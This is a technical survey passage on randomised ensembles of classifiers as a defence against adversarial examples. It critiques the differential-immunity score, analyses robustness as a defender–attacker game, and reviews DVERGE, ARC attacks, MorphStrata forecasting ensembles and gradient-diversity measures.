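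The score also does not depend on which pictures each attack fools. Suppose two attacks each fool both members of a pair on 50% of pictures. The table of fooling rates is then the same whether the attacks work on the same pictures or different ones, and each attack has a value of $1/51 = 0.02$. If both work on the same half of the pictures, expected robust accuracy against them is 50%. If they work on opposite halves, an attacker who chooses the right attack for each picture fools both members every time, and expected robust accuracy is zero.

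Averaging over pictures can also make a diverse ensemble look uniformly vulnerable. In the earlier example with two members at right angles, the attacker could fool either member but never both. If this is true of every picture, an attack on A fools A 100% of the time and B 0% of the time, an attack on B does the reverse, and the ensemble scores 1.

A third attack could target A on half the pictures and B on the rest. This mixed attack fools each member on 50% of pictures, so its value is 0.02 and the score falls from 1 to 0.02. Yet it does no more harm than the other two, because all three succeed half the time when the classifier picks either member with equal probability. An evaluator can therefore change the score drastically just by combining attacks already on the list.

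### Three DVERGE networks

Differential immunity can also be far too high if the list of attacks omits those on the whole ensemble. The clearest evidence comes from networks designed to minimise transfer between members.

*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) starts from the idea that networks rely on "non-robust features", patterns that help to predict the label but that a small change to the picture can disrupt. Networks trained separately on the same data tend to pick up similar features, which allows attacks to transfer between them. The DVERGE training method is designed to give each member of the ensemble different weaknesses, without necessarily removing them.

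Suppose the training data contain images of a cat and a truck. DVERGE alters the truck image slightly until it produces activations similar to the cat's in one hidden layer of one ensemble member. The altered image still looks like a truck, but that member is likely to classify it as a cat. DVERGE then trains the other members to label it "truck". It repeats this throughout training, using each member in turn to generate images for the others.

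Yang and colleagues say that this nearly eliminates the transfer of attacks within the ensemble. They designed it mainly for attackers who cannot see the networks' weights and must rely on transfer. Their system is also deterministic, because it averages the members' output probabilities. A white-box attack on a randomised ensemble is a harsher test than the one they intended.

Dbouk and Shanbhag ran that test on three publicly available DVERGE networks for CIFAR-10, with a draw probability of one third for each. PGD perturbations made against one member left each of the others about 87% accurate. The members had no resistance to perturbations made against themselves. If "no resistance" means a fooling rate of 100%, then each attack has a highest rate of 100% and a lowest rate of about 13%, and the ensemble's differential immunity is

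$$1 - \frac{13}{101} = 0.87.$$

That score is higher than any in Sengupta's thesis. Against any one of these attacks, the randomised ensemble would be correct about 58% of the time, because two of its three members are each about 87% accurate.

Attacks on the whole ensemble were much more effective. With an $\ell_\infty$ bound of $8/255$, expected robust accuracy was 43.36% under the averaged-gradient attack and only 14.88% under ARC, which targets the members in turn.

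Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) do not state the bound next to the 87% figure. They probably used $8/255$, since their general settings for PGD on CIFAR-10 specify that bound with 20 steps. However, their released code also tests the DVERGE ensemble at bounds from $1/255$ to $7/255$ and at $16/255$. If the 87% came from a smaller bound, the score of 0.87 would not be directly comparable with the accuracies at $8/255$.

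Adding ARC to the list would change the score greatly, to 0.45 at most. An accuracy of 14.88% means that ARC fools the three members on 85.12% of pictures on average. If it fools them equally often, its value is $1/86.12$, or about 0.01. The published result gives only the average, but even the most uneven rates compatible with it, 100%, 100% and 55.4%, would give a value of 0.45.

A value near zero could reflect only the mixing problem described above. If an attacker targeted each DVERGE member on a third of the pictures, the fooling rate would be about 42% for every member, and the value would be 0.02. But ARC did more than switch targets between pictures. If no perturbation fooled more than two of the three members, accuracy would be at least 33.3%. To reduce it to 14.88%, ARC must have fooled all three members at once on at least 55% of the pictures. PGD against a single member missed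 most of these shared weaknesses because its objective did not include fooling the others.

The score also differs little between the two attacks on the whole ensemble. It is 0.017 under the averaged-gradient attack, if that attack fools all members equally often, and 0.012 under ARC, even though expected robust accuracy is nearly three times as high under the averaged-gradient attack.

Dbouk and Shanbhag found a similar pattern with two other training methods. ADP encourages members to disagree about the labels they consider less likely, and TRS encourages them to have different gradients and smoother outputs. In both cases, members resisted perturbations made against other members but were not individually robust. ARC was stronger than the averaged-gradient attack on both ensembles, and much stronger on the TRS one.

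Ensembles with robust members may well have lower differential immunity. The five adversarially trained networks described earlier had an expected robust accuracy of 45.77% under ARC-R at the same bound, three times that of the DVERGE ensemble under ARC. Attacks fool a single network of this kind on about 58% of pictures. A comparable network from Dbouk and Shanbhag mislabels 24% of unaltered pictures, and transferred perturbations are unlikely to reduce that. If the five networks are similar, their differential immunity is at most about $1 - 24/59 = 0.59$, even if the list of attacks includes no joint attack, so someone choosing by this score would pick the DVERGE networks.

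### MorphStrata and forecasting error

*MorphStrata* applies differential immunity to networks that forecast time series. It builds on Morphence, a moving target defence that makes several copies of a trained network by adding random noise to all the weights. MorphStrata restricts the noise in each copy to one type of component, such as the attention layers. It retrains the copies on perturbed data, then for each query picks several at random and averages their forecasts.

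A forecast is not simply right or wrong, so the adapted score uses the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which measures the typical distance between forecast and outcome. For each attack and norm bound, it is

$$\frac{\text{highest RMSE} - \text{lowest RMSE}}{\text{highest RMSE}},$$

where the highest and lowest values are taken across the copies. The reported score is the minimum over attackers and bounds. *MorphStrata* says that this keeps the "scale-free interpretation" of the original. In fact the original is not scale-free, because of the added 1s. The adaptation is, because it leaves them out.

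The experiments compare noise in one component with noise in all weights, using data on weather (JENA), electricity load (ECL) and household energy use (AEP). The attacks are FGSM and two iterative versions of it: BIM, which starts from the unaltered input, and PGD, which starts from a random perturbation. For each of the nine combinations of dataset and attack, every ensemble has one score and an RMSE at each of four norm bounds. The table shows what changes when the noise is confined to one component.

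| Dataset and attack | Score, noise in all weights | Score, MorphStrata | Change in weight distance | Error with MorphStrata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JENA, FGSM | 0.0041 | 0.0397 | −2.8% | Higher at all four bounds |
| JENA, BIM | 0.0305 | 0.0819 | +7.5% | Lower at all four |
| JENA, PGD | 0.1274 | 0.0525 | +0.8% | Higher at all four |
| ECL, FGSM | 0.0158 | 0.1497 | −7.5% | Higher at three, lower at one |
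| ECL, BIM | 0.1418 | 0.0834 | −11.2% | Higher at all four |
| ECL, PGD | 0.0635 | 0.0216 | −0.6% | Lower at three, higher at one |
| AEP, FGSM | 0.0133 | 0.0180 | +34.2% | Lower at all four |
| AEP, BIM | 0.0384 | 0.0085 | +17.9% | Lower at all four |
| AEP, PGD | 0.0090 | 0.0216 | +9.0% | Lower at all four |

If a higher score meant a better defence, the error would fall wherever the score rises and rise wherever the score falls. This happens at every bound in five of the nine cases. In two others, JENA with FGSM and AEP with BIM, the error moves in the same direction as the score at every bound. In the remaining two, both on ECL, it does so at three of the four bounds in each. Going by the majority of bounds, the score predicts the direction of the change in error correctly in five cases and wrongly in four, which is close to chance. Nine comparisons on three datasets are too few to measure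 a correlation, but they give no reason to use the score as a substitute for the error.

The contradiction is most striking on JENA with FGSM, where the score rises almost tenfold while the RMSE at the largest bound rises from 0.072 to 0.303. Even the undefended network has a lower RMSE, 0.159. The problem with weak members might explain this, since a few badly damaged copies would increase both the average error and the gap between the best and worst copies. The contradiction on AEP with BIM is much less serious, because MorphStrata reduces the error there by less than 0.5%.

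The adapted score also inherits the problem with weak attacks. Forecasts are never perfect, so every copy has some error even without an attack. If the copies are about equally accurate on unaltered data, an attack too weak to affect them has a value near zero and may determine the score.

*MorphStrata* also measures weight distance, the Euclidean distance between two copies when each is treated as a single vector of weights. It reports that larger distances go with better defence. The table supports this somewhat better than it supports differential immunity. Distance and error move in the expected directions at every bound in six cases and at most of the bounds in a seventh. Much of the evidence comes from AEP, though, where the distance grew and the error fell under all three attacks.

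Weight distance can also mislead, because it doesn't measure what the networks do. Reordering a network's hidden units along with their connections changes the list of weights a great deal but leaves every output the same, so any attack on the original transfers perfectly to the reordered copy. MorphStrata's copies all start from the same trained network, so this is less of a concern for them than for networks trained from different starting points.

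### The case for differential immunity

The best defence of differential immunity is that it measures how much an ensemble could gain from switching, not how robust it is. Sengupta and colleagues introduced it for a similar purpose, to express when "there is something to be gained by switching", and calculated MTDeep's accuracy under attack separately.

The formula has a clear meaning for an ensemble with $M$ equally vulnerable members. Suppose each attack fools its target at rate $H$ and every other member at rate $L$. A single member fails at rate $H$, whereas a system that draws all members equally often fails at rate $(H + (M-1)L)/M$. Switching therefore reduces the fooling rate by the proportion

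$$\frac{M-1}{M}\left(1 - \frac{L}{H}\right).$$

Apart from the added 1, the expression in brackets is the differential immunity. Seen this way, the pair with rates of 100% and 50% deserves its higher score. If its two members are equally vulnerable, switching lowers the fooling rate from 100% to 75%, while for the pair with rates of 10% and 8%, switching lowers it only from 10% to 9%.

Judged this way, the score also does better in the comparison between DVERGE and adversarial training. Randomisation raised accuracy from about zero for a single DVERGE member to 14.88%, but five adversarially trained networks gained only 3.8 points over a single one. In another test by Dbouk and Shanbhag, with $\ell_2$ attacks, even eight separately trained robust networks gained less than 3 points. Ranking the ensembles by the score would thus favour the less robust one, but it would correctly identify which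 benefits more from switching.

It still greatly overstated the benefit, since the DVERGE rates suggested a gain of about 58 points. For two members, the overstatement follows from Dbouk and Shanbhag's formula, in which the benefit of hiding the draw is half of $s$, the share of inputs on which an attacker can fool either member separately but not both with one perturbation. If the two members are equally vulnerable and each individual attack is as strong as possible against its target, then wherever the attack on A also fools B, either one perturbation fools both members or no perturbation fools A, so the input does not count towards $s$. $s$ is therefore at most $H - L$, and less if a joint attack finds shared perturbations that the individual attacks missed.

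Under these conditions, a small gap between the two rates therefore rules out a large benefit from switching, while a large gap only leaves one possible. Adding joint attacks such as ARC to the list makes it less likely that a high score is due to an oversight, and would have immediately exposed the problem with DVERGE. But a joint attack that fools different members on different pictures can also push the score close to zero when switching works well. To tell these cases apart, the evaluator has to count how many members each perturbation fools on each picture. If the draw probabilities are equal, those counts also give the expected accuracy under that attack.

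## Robustness as the value of a game between defender and attacker

Differential immunity uses only the highest and lowest fooling rates of each attack and does not depend on how often the system uses each member, whereas the game value uses every rate in the table. The defender chooses the probability of drawing each member, and the attacker learns these probabilities and picks the attack that works best against them. The score is the resulting average fooling rate, so lower is better. A game value of 70% means that the defender can keep the average fooling rate of every listed attack at or below 70%, but cannot guarantee a lower limit.

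### The linear programme

Let $F_{iu}$ be the fooling rate of attack $u$ on member $i$, in per cent. If the system draws member $i$ with probability $\alpha_i$, the attack succeeds at the rate $\sum_i \alpha_i F_{iu}$. The game value is

$$V = \min_{\alpha} \max_u \sum_i \alpha_i F_{iu}.$$

Finding it is a linear programme, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly:

$$\text{minimise } v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \alpha_i F_{iu} \le v \ \text{ for every attack } u, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0.$$

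The attacker's corresponding problem is to choose attacks at random, with probabilities $q_u$, so that the average fooling rate is high for every member. The two problems have the same optimal value by von Neumann's minimax theorem, which makes a solution easy to check. If some mixture of attacks fools every member at least 70% of the time, the defender cannot bring the rate below 70% with any draw probabilities.

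The game value avoids several faults of differential immunity. It separates the two ten-member ensembles that both had perfect differential immunity, giving 90% for the one that nearly always fails and 10% for the other. Adding a network that always fails does not improve the game value, because the defender never draws it. Adding a weak attack does not make the ensemble look more robust, because the attacker still chooses the strong one.

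### The MNIST and ImageNet ensembles

Sengupta and colleagues calculated the best draw probabilities for their three MNIST networks as 0.274 for the CNN, 0.061 for the MLP and 0.665 for the HRNN. The table compares these probabilities with three alternatives, using the fooling rates given earlier. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Draw probabilities | Attack made against the CNN | Attack made against the MLP | Attack made against the HRNN | Worst attack |
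|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN only | 88.4 | 52.5 | 25.4 | 88.4 |
| One third each | 72.1 | 75.5 | 59.2 | 75.5 |
| CNN 0.293, HRNN 0.707 | 71.3 | 69.1 | 71.3 | 71.3 |
| CNN 0.274, MLP 0.061, HRNN 0.665 | 70.8 | 70.8 | 70.8 | 70.8 |

The CNN is the best single network, with a worst fooling rate of 88.4%. Switching between networks lowers this to 70.8%. An attacker who uses the three attacks with probabilities of about 0.63, 0.22 and 0.15 fools each network about 71% of the time, so the defender cannot do better.

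Almost all of the gain comes from combining the CNN and the HRNN, since adding the MLP lowers the fooling rate by only half a percentage point. The HRNN classifies two thirds of the queries even though its worst-case fooling rate, 90.4%, is higher than the CNN's. The attack responsible for that rate fools the CNN on only a quarter of the pictures, so using the CNN for a modest share of the queries is enough to weaken it.

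For the six ImageNet networks, the defender's best strategy is to choose CaffeNet with probability 0.171, GoogLeNet with 0.241, VGG-19 with 0.401 and ResNet-152 with 0.187, and never to use the other two. The game value is an error rate of 58.1%, compared with 64.6% for choosing uniformly at random and 77.8% for the best single network. The corresponding accuracy is 41.9%, so the 42.9% mentioned earlier is about one percentage point higher than the table's figures imply.

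### Accuracy on clean inputs

A defender who considers only attacks might choose a system that serves ordinary users badly. MTDeep therefore treats the user as either an attacker or a legitimate user. If a share $w$ of queries comes from attackers and member $i$ has accuracy $C_i$ on unaltered inputs, the defender maximises

$$w\Big(100 - \max_u \sum_i \alpha_i F_{iu}\Big) + (1-w)\sum_i \alpha_i C_i.$$

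This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other observes it before responding. This order suits a classifier that is already running when the attacker begins to study it. Sengupta and colleagues solve the game with a mixed-integer programme, which represents the attacker's choice with variables that are either 0 or 1. An ordinary linear programme would give the same answer here, because the attacker's best attack is always the worst one for the defender.

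On MNIST the trade-off hardly matters, since the three networks are 98.3% to 99.1% accurate on unaltered digits. If there are no attackers, the best choice is to use the CNN all the time. Mixing in the HRNN becomes worthwhile once attackers send more than about 1.6% of the queries. Above about 6%, the best probabilities are the same as if every query were an attack, and accuracy on unaltered digits is still 98.8%. (The preprint gives 98.2% for an equal draw, which cannot be right, because it is lower than the accuracy of any of the three networks. Their average is 98.7%.)

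The loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures is larger on ImageNet. ResNet-152 alone is 95.5% accurate on unaltered pictures and 16.0% accurate under its worst attack. The draw probabilities that are best against attacks lower the first figure to 91.7% and raise the second to 41.9%. Which system is better depends on $w$, which the defender usually has to guess.

### The adversarially trained ensemble

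For the adversarially trained MNIST networks, only two of the four attacks affect the result. The Carlini–Wagner attack fools the CNN on 20% of pictures and the MLP on 10%, while the FGSM attack made against the HRNN fools them on 2.4% and 36.8%. If the system draws the CNN with probability $a$ and the MLP otherwise, the two rates are equal when

$$20a + 10(1-a) = 2.4a + 36.8(1-a),$$

which gives $a = 0.604$. The game value is therefore 16.0%, with about 60% of queries going to the CNN, 40% to the MLP and none to the HRNN. The CNN alone has a worst fooling rate of 20%, and an equal draw among all three has 23.3%.

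The preprint instead gives MTDeep a fooling rate of about 24%, which is worse than using the CNN alone. As Sengupta and colleagues point out, the optimal strategy can't be worse than the best single network, because the defender could always draw that network. The 24% looks like the result of drawing each network with equal probability.

The four-point gain over the CNN is weak evidence that switching helps here, because the Carlini–Wagner rates come from only 20 pictures. If the attack had fooled the MLP on two more pictures, its rate on the MLP would also be 20%, and switching would gain nothing.

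### Attacks outside the table

The game value holds only for the listed attacks, and Sengupta and colleagues don't claim otherwise. For the three DVERGE networks, the value is about 42% against attacks on single members, but ARC's joint attack raised the fooling rate to 85%.

In the table, the attacker must also use the same attack, or the same random mixture of attacks, on every picture. In the earlier example, each of two attacks fools both members of a pair on a different half of the pictures, so the game value is 50%, although the expected error is 100%. The game value is therefore a lower bound on the expected error, even if the attacker has no attacks beyond those in the table.

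A longer list of attacks brings the value closer to the true error. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts* (Rathbun et al., 2022) uses such a list, which includes attacks on several models at once, and calculates an equilibrium between these attacks and a set of defences. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (Perdomo and Singer) studies the attacker's problem, in which the optimal attack chooses at random between perturbations. An attacker who has to move first needs this randomness, because the defender could otherwise switch to whichever member resists the chosen perturbation.

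### Any perturbation within the bound

If the attacker can choose any permitted perturbation separately for each picture, the value of the game is the lowest expected error the defender can achieve by setting the probabilities of drawing each classifier. Dbouk and Shanbhag's 2023 results for this version of the game apply to any kind of classifier and any closed, bounded set of perturbations.

For two members, the calculation needs only four shares of the inputs:

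- $s$, where the attacker can fool either member but not both at once
- $b$, where one perturbation fools both
- $c_1$, where the attacker can fool only member 1
- $c_2$, where the attacker can fool only member 2

On the inputs in $s$, the attacker fools whichever member the system draws more often. The expected error is therefore

$$E = s\max(\alpha_1, \alpha_2) + b + c_1\alpha_1 + c_2\alpha_2.$$

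Suppose $s$ is 30%, $b$ is 20%, $c_1$ is zero and $c_2$ is 10%. The members' own errors are then 50% and 60%, and the ensemble's error depends on the draw as follows.

| Probability of drawing member 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected error | 60% | 50% | 40% | 42% | 50% |

The error follows one straight line from 0 to 0.5 and another from 0.5 to 1, so the minimum is always at 0, 0.5 or 1. This is why an uneven draw can never be the only optimum for two members. Comparing the three points shows that an equal draw beats both members exactly when

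$$s > |e_1 - e_2|,$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the members' errors. Here $s$ is 30% and the errors differ by 10 points, so mixing helps. A robust network paired with a fragile one seldom meets this condition, because their errors are too far apart.

The 60/40 draw for the adversarially trained MNIST networks is consistent with this result. It was optimal against attackers who must choose one attack for all pictures, because it made two such attacks equally successful. An attacker who chooses a perturbation for each picture only needs to know which network is more likely to be drawn, and that is the same network at 60/40 as at 90/10.

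With three members, the defender can always find an optimal strategy among ten sets of draw probabilities. These are to use one member, draw two equally often, draw all three equally often, or draw one half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each. MTDeep draws its members with probabilities 0.274, 0.061 and 0.665, which is not one of the ten sets, so at least one of the ten would do as well or better against an unrestricted attacker.

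For larger ensembles, Dbouk and Shanbhag proposed an iterative search. It starts with equal probabilities, attacks every training picture and records how often each member fails. It then shifts probability away from the members that failed most and repeats with smaller steps. In one ensemble of five MobileNets, the search dropped the fifth network and gave the other four equal probabilities. This raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 48.91%, from 48.05% when all five were equally likely to be drawn.

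The search provably converges to the best probabilities, but only if the attack always finds the most damaging perturbation. ARC cannot guarantee this for neural networks. If ARC finds the weaknesses of some members more easily than those of others, the search will favour the members whose weaknesses ARC misses.

### When a mixture beats its members

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, extend the two-member condition to any number of members, including the infinitely many versions of a network that random noise can produce. For each input, they take the total draw probability of the members that the attacker can fool separately and subtract the largest total that one perturbation can fool. They call the difference the matching penny gap, after a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other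 wins if they don't. Averaged over the inputs, it gives an exact formula:

$$\text{error of the mixture} = \text{average error of the members} - \text{average gap}.$$

The average over the members weights each member by its probability of being drawn. A mixture beats its best member exactly when the average gap exceeds the difference between the members' average error and the best member's error.

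*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with inputs on a line. Half of all inputs have label A and lie at 0. The rest have label B, half of these at −1 and half at 1. The attacker can move any input by up to 1. Member L answers B only to the left of −0.5, and member R answers B only to the right of 0.5.

Each member alone has an error of 100%. The attacker moves every B input to 0, where both members answer A, and moves the A inputs left to fool L or right to fool R. If the system draws L and R with equal probability, it still misclassifies every B input, but either move on an A input fools only one member. The matching penny gap is one half on the A inputs and zero on the B inputs, so the average gap is a quarter and the mixture's error is 75%.

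Mixing clearly beats both members in this example, but a classifier that always answers A does better still. Its error is only 50%, because it gets every A input right whatever the attacker does. Meunier and colleagues use the example to motivate randomised defences. It shows that randomising can beat these two members, but not that it can beat every deterministic classifier.

The main theorem of Meunier and colleagues is that the game has the same value whether the defender or the attacker moves first, provided that both may randomise. The loss must be bounded and meet a mild continuity condition, as misclassification does for networks with continuous activation functions. If the set of members is finite, an exact equilibrium exists. Otherwise the defender may only be able to get arbitrarily close to one. The theorem establishes what the defender can achieve by randomising, but not whether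 a deterministic classifier could achieve the same.

Meunier and colleagues also trained mixtures of up to four ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10. Under a version of PGD adapted to mixtures, their accuracy was more than one percentage point higher than that of a single adversarially trained network. Training two networks took about four times as long as training one, and training four took twelve times as long. Such attacks overstated the accuracy of Dbouk and Shanbhag's ensembles by 1.9 to 3.5 points compared with ARC-R, so a gain of about one point may not be real.

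### When a mixture beats every deterministic classifier

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that for every randomised classifier with two labels, some deterministic classifier is at least as robust, so a defender who may use any deterministic classifier gains no robustness by randomising.

Let $h(x)$ be the probability that the randomised classifier answers B, and let a deterministic classifier answer B whenever $h(x)$ is above a threshold $t$. For an input with label B, the attacker's best move is to make $h$ as small as possible, say 0.3. The randomised classifier then fails with probability 0.7. The deterministic classifier fails if $t$ is 0.3 or more, which is true of 70% of the thresholds between 0 and 1. The same reasoning works for label A. Averaged over all thresholds, the deterministic classifiers have the same error as the randomised one, so at least one of them does as well or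 better.

In the example with L and R, $h$ is 0.5 at the two ends and 0 in the middle. Any threshold below 0.5 gives a classifier with an error of 100%, and any other threshold gives the classifier that always answers A, with an error of 50%. The average of these errors is 75%, the same as the mixture's error. Turning a mixture into a vote can therefore raise or lower the error, depending on the threshold.

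The deterministic replacement for a randomised ensemble is a weighted vote of the same members. The replacement for a classifier that adds noise to its input is a slight generalisation of the smoothed classifier. These replacements may be more complex than any single member, which is how a mixture of linear classifiers can beat every linear classifier. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give a small two-label example in which the best linear classifier has an error of 1/3 and a mixture of two has an error of 1/4.

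Pinot and colleagues seem to prove the opposite, also for two labels. They prove that for any deterministic classifier, there is a mixture that performs better. But they assume that the attacker incurs a penalty, such as a fixed amount $\lambda$ for every input moved, and they measure performance by the error minus this penalty. Their mixture uses the original classifier with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise uses a second one, trained against the best attack on the original. For the fixed penalty, $\alpha$ must be greater than both $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$.

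The condition on $\alpha$ shows where the advantage comes from. Suppose $\lambda = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.8$. Fooling only the second classifier gains the attacker 0.2, which is less than the penalty $\lambda$, so inputs that are vulnerable only through that classifier are not worth attacking. As the penalty approaches zero, the range of allowed values for $\alpha$ shrinks to nothing. The threshold argument also no longer holds when attacks are penalised, because an attacker who knows the threshold can avoid penalties by not making moves that would fail. The two theorems are therefore consistent, but an evaluation with a fixed norm bound and no penalty matches the setting of Gnecco Heredia and colleagues.

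Pinot and colleagues also prove that the game with a penalty has no equilibrium if neither side may randomise. For any deterministic classifier and attack, at least one player could do better by changing strategy. They conclude that no deterministic defence can withstand every attack. However, a deterministic classifier with the lowest possible worst-case error could still exist, since an equilibrium requires more than that.

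With more than two labels, randomisation can beat every deterministic classifier even when the attacker incurs no penalty for changing inputs. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, give an example with five equally likely inputs, each with a different label, arranged in a ring. The attacker can move any two neighbouring inputs to the same point. A deterministic classifier must give one answer there, so it can protect only one of the two. It can therefore protect at most two of the five inputs, and its error is at least 3/5. A randomised classifier can give each neighbour's label half the time at the shared points, which reduces the error to 1/2.

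With only two labels, the labels around such a ring would have to alternate, so the ring would have an even number of inputs and a deterministic classifier could protect every other one. Randomisation would then have no advantage, as the threshold argument implies.

For any finite set of inputs, the best deterministic classifier solves an integer programme in which each input is protected either fully or not at all. The best randomised classifier solves the same programme with fractions allowed. The 2025 work proves that the two solutions can differ only if the conflicts between inputs contain certain structures, one of which is a ring. It also constructs cases in which randomisation lowers the error by nearly 50 percentage points, but these do not show how often such gains occur with photographs. If the attacker cannot move any two inputs with different labels to the same point, a deterministic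 classifier with no errors exists and randomisation cannot improve on it, although training may not find it.

A designer can also fix random noise in advance, as Lucas and colleagues did in their deterministic versions of random defences. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that, with enough noise samples, the resulting classifier very probably has an adversarial loss close to the original's.

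### Robustness per computation

The strongest practical argument for a randomised ensemble may be that it takes less computation to run, since the deterministic vote that matches or beats a two-label mixture has to run every member. Dbouk and Shanbhag compared randomised ensembles trained by BARRE with deterministic ones trained by MRBoost. With four ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under ARC was 52.13% for the randomised ensemble and 52.15% for the deterministic one, but the randomised ensemble needed 1.1 billion operations per image and the deterministic one 4.4 billion. A single adversarially trained ResNet-18 also needs 1.1 billion operations and reached 48.7%.

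The saving is only in computation, because both ensembles have to store all four networks. The comparison also assumes that the attacker gets one try per picture, which favours the randomised ensemble.

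## Measures of how far members share weaknesses

Expected robust accuracy and the game value depend on how far members share weaknesses, but also on the attacks used, and a weak attack makes both look too good. Several groups have tried to measure shared weaknesses more directly, using the members' gradients, their outputs or the images they misclassify. Most of these measures take far less computation than an attack on the whole ensemble, and designers can train an ensemble to score well on some of them. The groups mostly tested ensembles that average their members' outputs or take a vote, so their accuracy figures do not apply directly to a classifier that picks one member at random.

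### The angle between gradients

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, start from the gradient of each member's loss. If two gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ point the same way, a perturbation that raises one loss probably raises the other. Kariyappa and Qureshi measure this alignment by the cosine similarity,

$$\mathrm{CS}(g_1, g_2) = \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_1\|\,\|g_2\|},$$

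which is 1 for gradients in the same direction, 0 for gradients at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For larger ensembles they take the highest value over all pairs, called the coherence. A maximum is awkward to minimise by gradient descent, so in training they use a smooth substitute, the gradient alignment loss (GAL):

$$\mathrm{GAL} = \log \sum_{a<b} \exp \mathrm{CS}(g_a, g_b).$$

Calculating GAL requires labelled images, white-box access and one gradient per member for each image. GAL values are comparable only between ensembles of the same size, because they depend on the number of members. When all the members' gradients are at right angles to each other, GAL is 1.10 for three members and 2.30 for five.

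Kariyappa and Qureshi trained ensembles of five ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with perturbations made against a separately trained ensemble of the same design. With an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 0.03 on pixel values from 0 to 1, the strongest of five attacks left an ordinary ensemble with 8.6% accuracy and one trained with GAL with 50.0%. With a bound of 0.09, the figures were 3.2% and 11.7%. Ensemble adversarial training alone did better at the smaller bound, with 65.9%, and adding GAL raised this to 71.3%. All of these attacks were black-box, the only kind GAL was meant to resist.

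Adam and Speciel (2020), in *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks*, turn the angles into a share of directions. Let $h_i(x)$ be the gradient of member $i$'s confidence in the correct label. Their gradient diversity rating is the average, over test inputs, of

$$R(x) = \Pr_v\big[\, v \cdot h_i(x) < 0 \ \text{ for every member } i \,\big],$$

where $v$ is a random direction. It estimates how many directions lower every member's confidence at once, so a low rating is good. A single network scores 0.5, because half of all directions lower its confidence, and so does any number of identical copies. If $M$ gradients are at right angles, the rating is $1/2^M$. For two members whose gradients form an angle $\theta$, it is $(180° - \theta)/360°$. From five members upwards there is no direct formula, and Adam and Speciel suggest sampling random directions.

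They tested the rating on ensembles of three networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, training some to have a low rating and recombining the members to get more ensembles. Ensembles with lower ratings tended to resist attacks better, although PGD with a large bound succeeded whatever the rating. The evidence is modest because many of the ensembles shared members and the two iterative attacks ran on only 500 images.

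Adam and Speciel also count an attack as successful only if all three members give the same wrong label. A randomised ensemble could therefore fail on two queries out of three without any attack being counted as successful.

For the same experiments they define a collaboration rating, which is this success rate divided by the product of the members' individual fooling rates. A value near 1 should mean that the members fail independently. But if an attack gives all three members the same wrong label on every picture, the rating is also $1/(1 \times 1 \times 1) = 1$. If it does so on only 10% of pictures, the rating is $0.1/0.1^3 = 100$, which is far worse even though the ensemble is far more robust. Differential immunity can have the same problem.

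### Why differing gradients are not enough

The size of the perturbation needed to reach two members' decision boundaries depends on the input's distance from those boundaries as well as on the angle between the members' gradients. If two linear members each have a decision boundary at distance $d$ from the input, and the directions to the boundaries form an angle $\theta$, the shortest perturbation that reaches both has an $\ell_2$ length of $d/\cos(\theta/2)$.

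| Angle | Cosine similarity | Gradient diversity rating | Length for boundaries at 0.6 | Length for boundaries at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 1.13 |
| 120° | −0.5 | 0.17 | 1.20 | 1.60 |
| 180° | −1 | 0 | Impossible | Impossible |

Two pairs of members can have the same cosine similarity and gradient diversity rating but different expected accuracy under attack. Suppose the attacker's limit is 1 and the two members' gradients are at right angles. If both boundaries are at 0.8, expected accuracy is 50%, as in the earlier example. If both are at 0.6, a perturbation of length 0.85 fools both members and expected accuracy is zero. Even with opposite gradients, the best possible result on either measure, choosing between the members with equal probability gives an expected accuracy of only 50% if the attacker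 can fool each one separately.

Adding members whose loss gradients are at right angles to each other improves the gradient diversity rating much faster than it improves robustness. With ten such members, fewer than one direction in a thousand lowers every member's confidence, but an attacker can find one immediately by scaling the members' loss gradients to equal length and adding them up. The perturbation in that direction needs to be only $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ times as long as for one member. If each member's decision boundary is 0.3 away, a perturbation of length 0.95 is enough to fool all ten.

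Right angles can protect an ensemble even less under the max norm. In the earlier example, each coordinate of the perturbation affects only one member. If the attacker may change each coordinate by up to 1, the perturbation $(1, 1)$ fools both members, because the change that fools A uses up none of the allowance for fooling B. Members of a real ensemble rarely rely on separate pixels, so the conflict between their perturbations seldom disappears completely. Still, most experiments with these measures use the max norm, where the geometric argument for right angles is weakest.

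Neural networks add another difficulty, because their gradients change from one point to the next. *TRS* (2021), which introduced the TRS method mentioned earlier, notes that two decision boundaries can be at right angles almost everywhere and still lie arbitrarily close together. For example, two very fine saw-tooth lines can run side by side, with one rising at 45° wherever the other falls at 45°. Any perturbation that goes well past one line also crosses the other.

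### Transfer probability and smoothness

*TRS* measures shared weakness by the probability that a perturbation made against member $F$ also fools member $G$. An input counts if both members label it correctly when unaltered and both mislabel it after the attack on $F$:

$$T(F, G) = \Pr\big[F(x) = G(x) = y,\ F(x') \ne y,\ G(x') \ne y\big].$$

This measure requires an attack and a set of labelled inputs. Its value depends on the attack, and an attack aimed at $F$ alone can miss perturbations that fool both members, as happened with the DVERGE networks. A pair can also get a low value because its members are inaccurate, since inputs that either member mislabels without an attack don't count.

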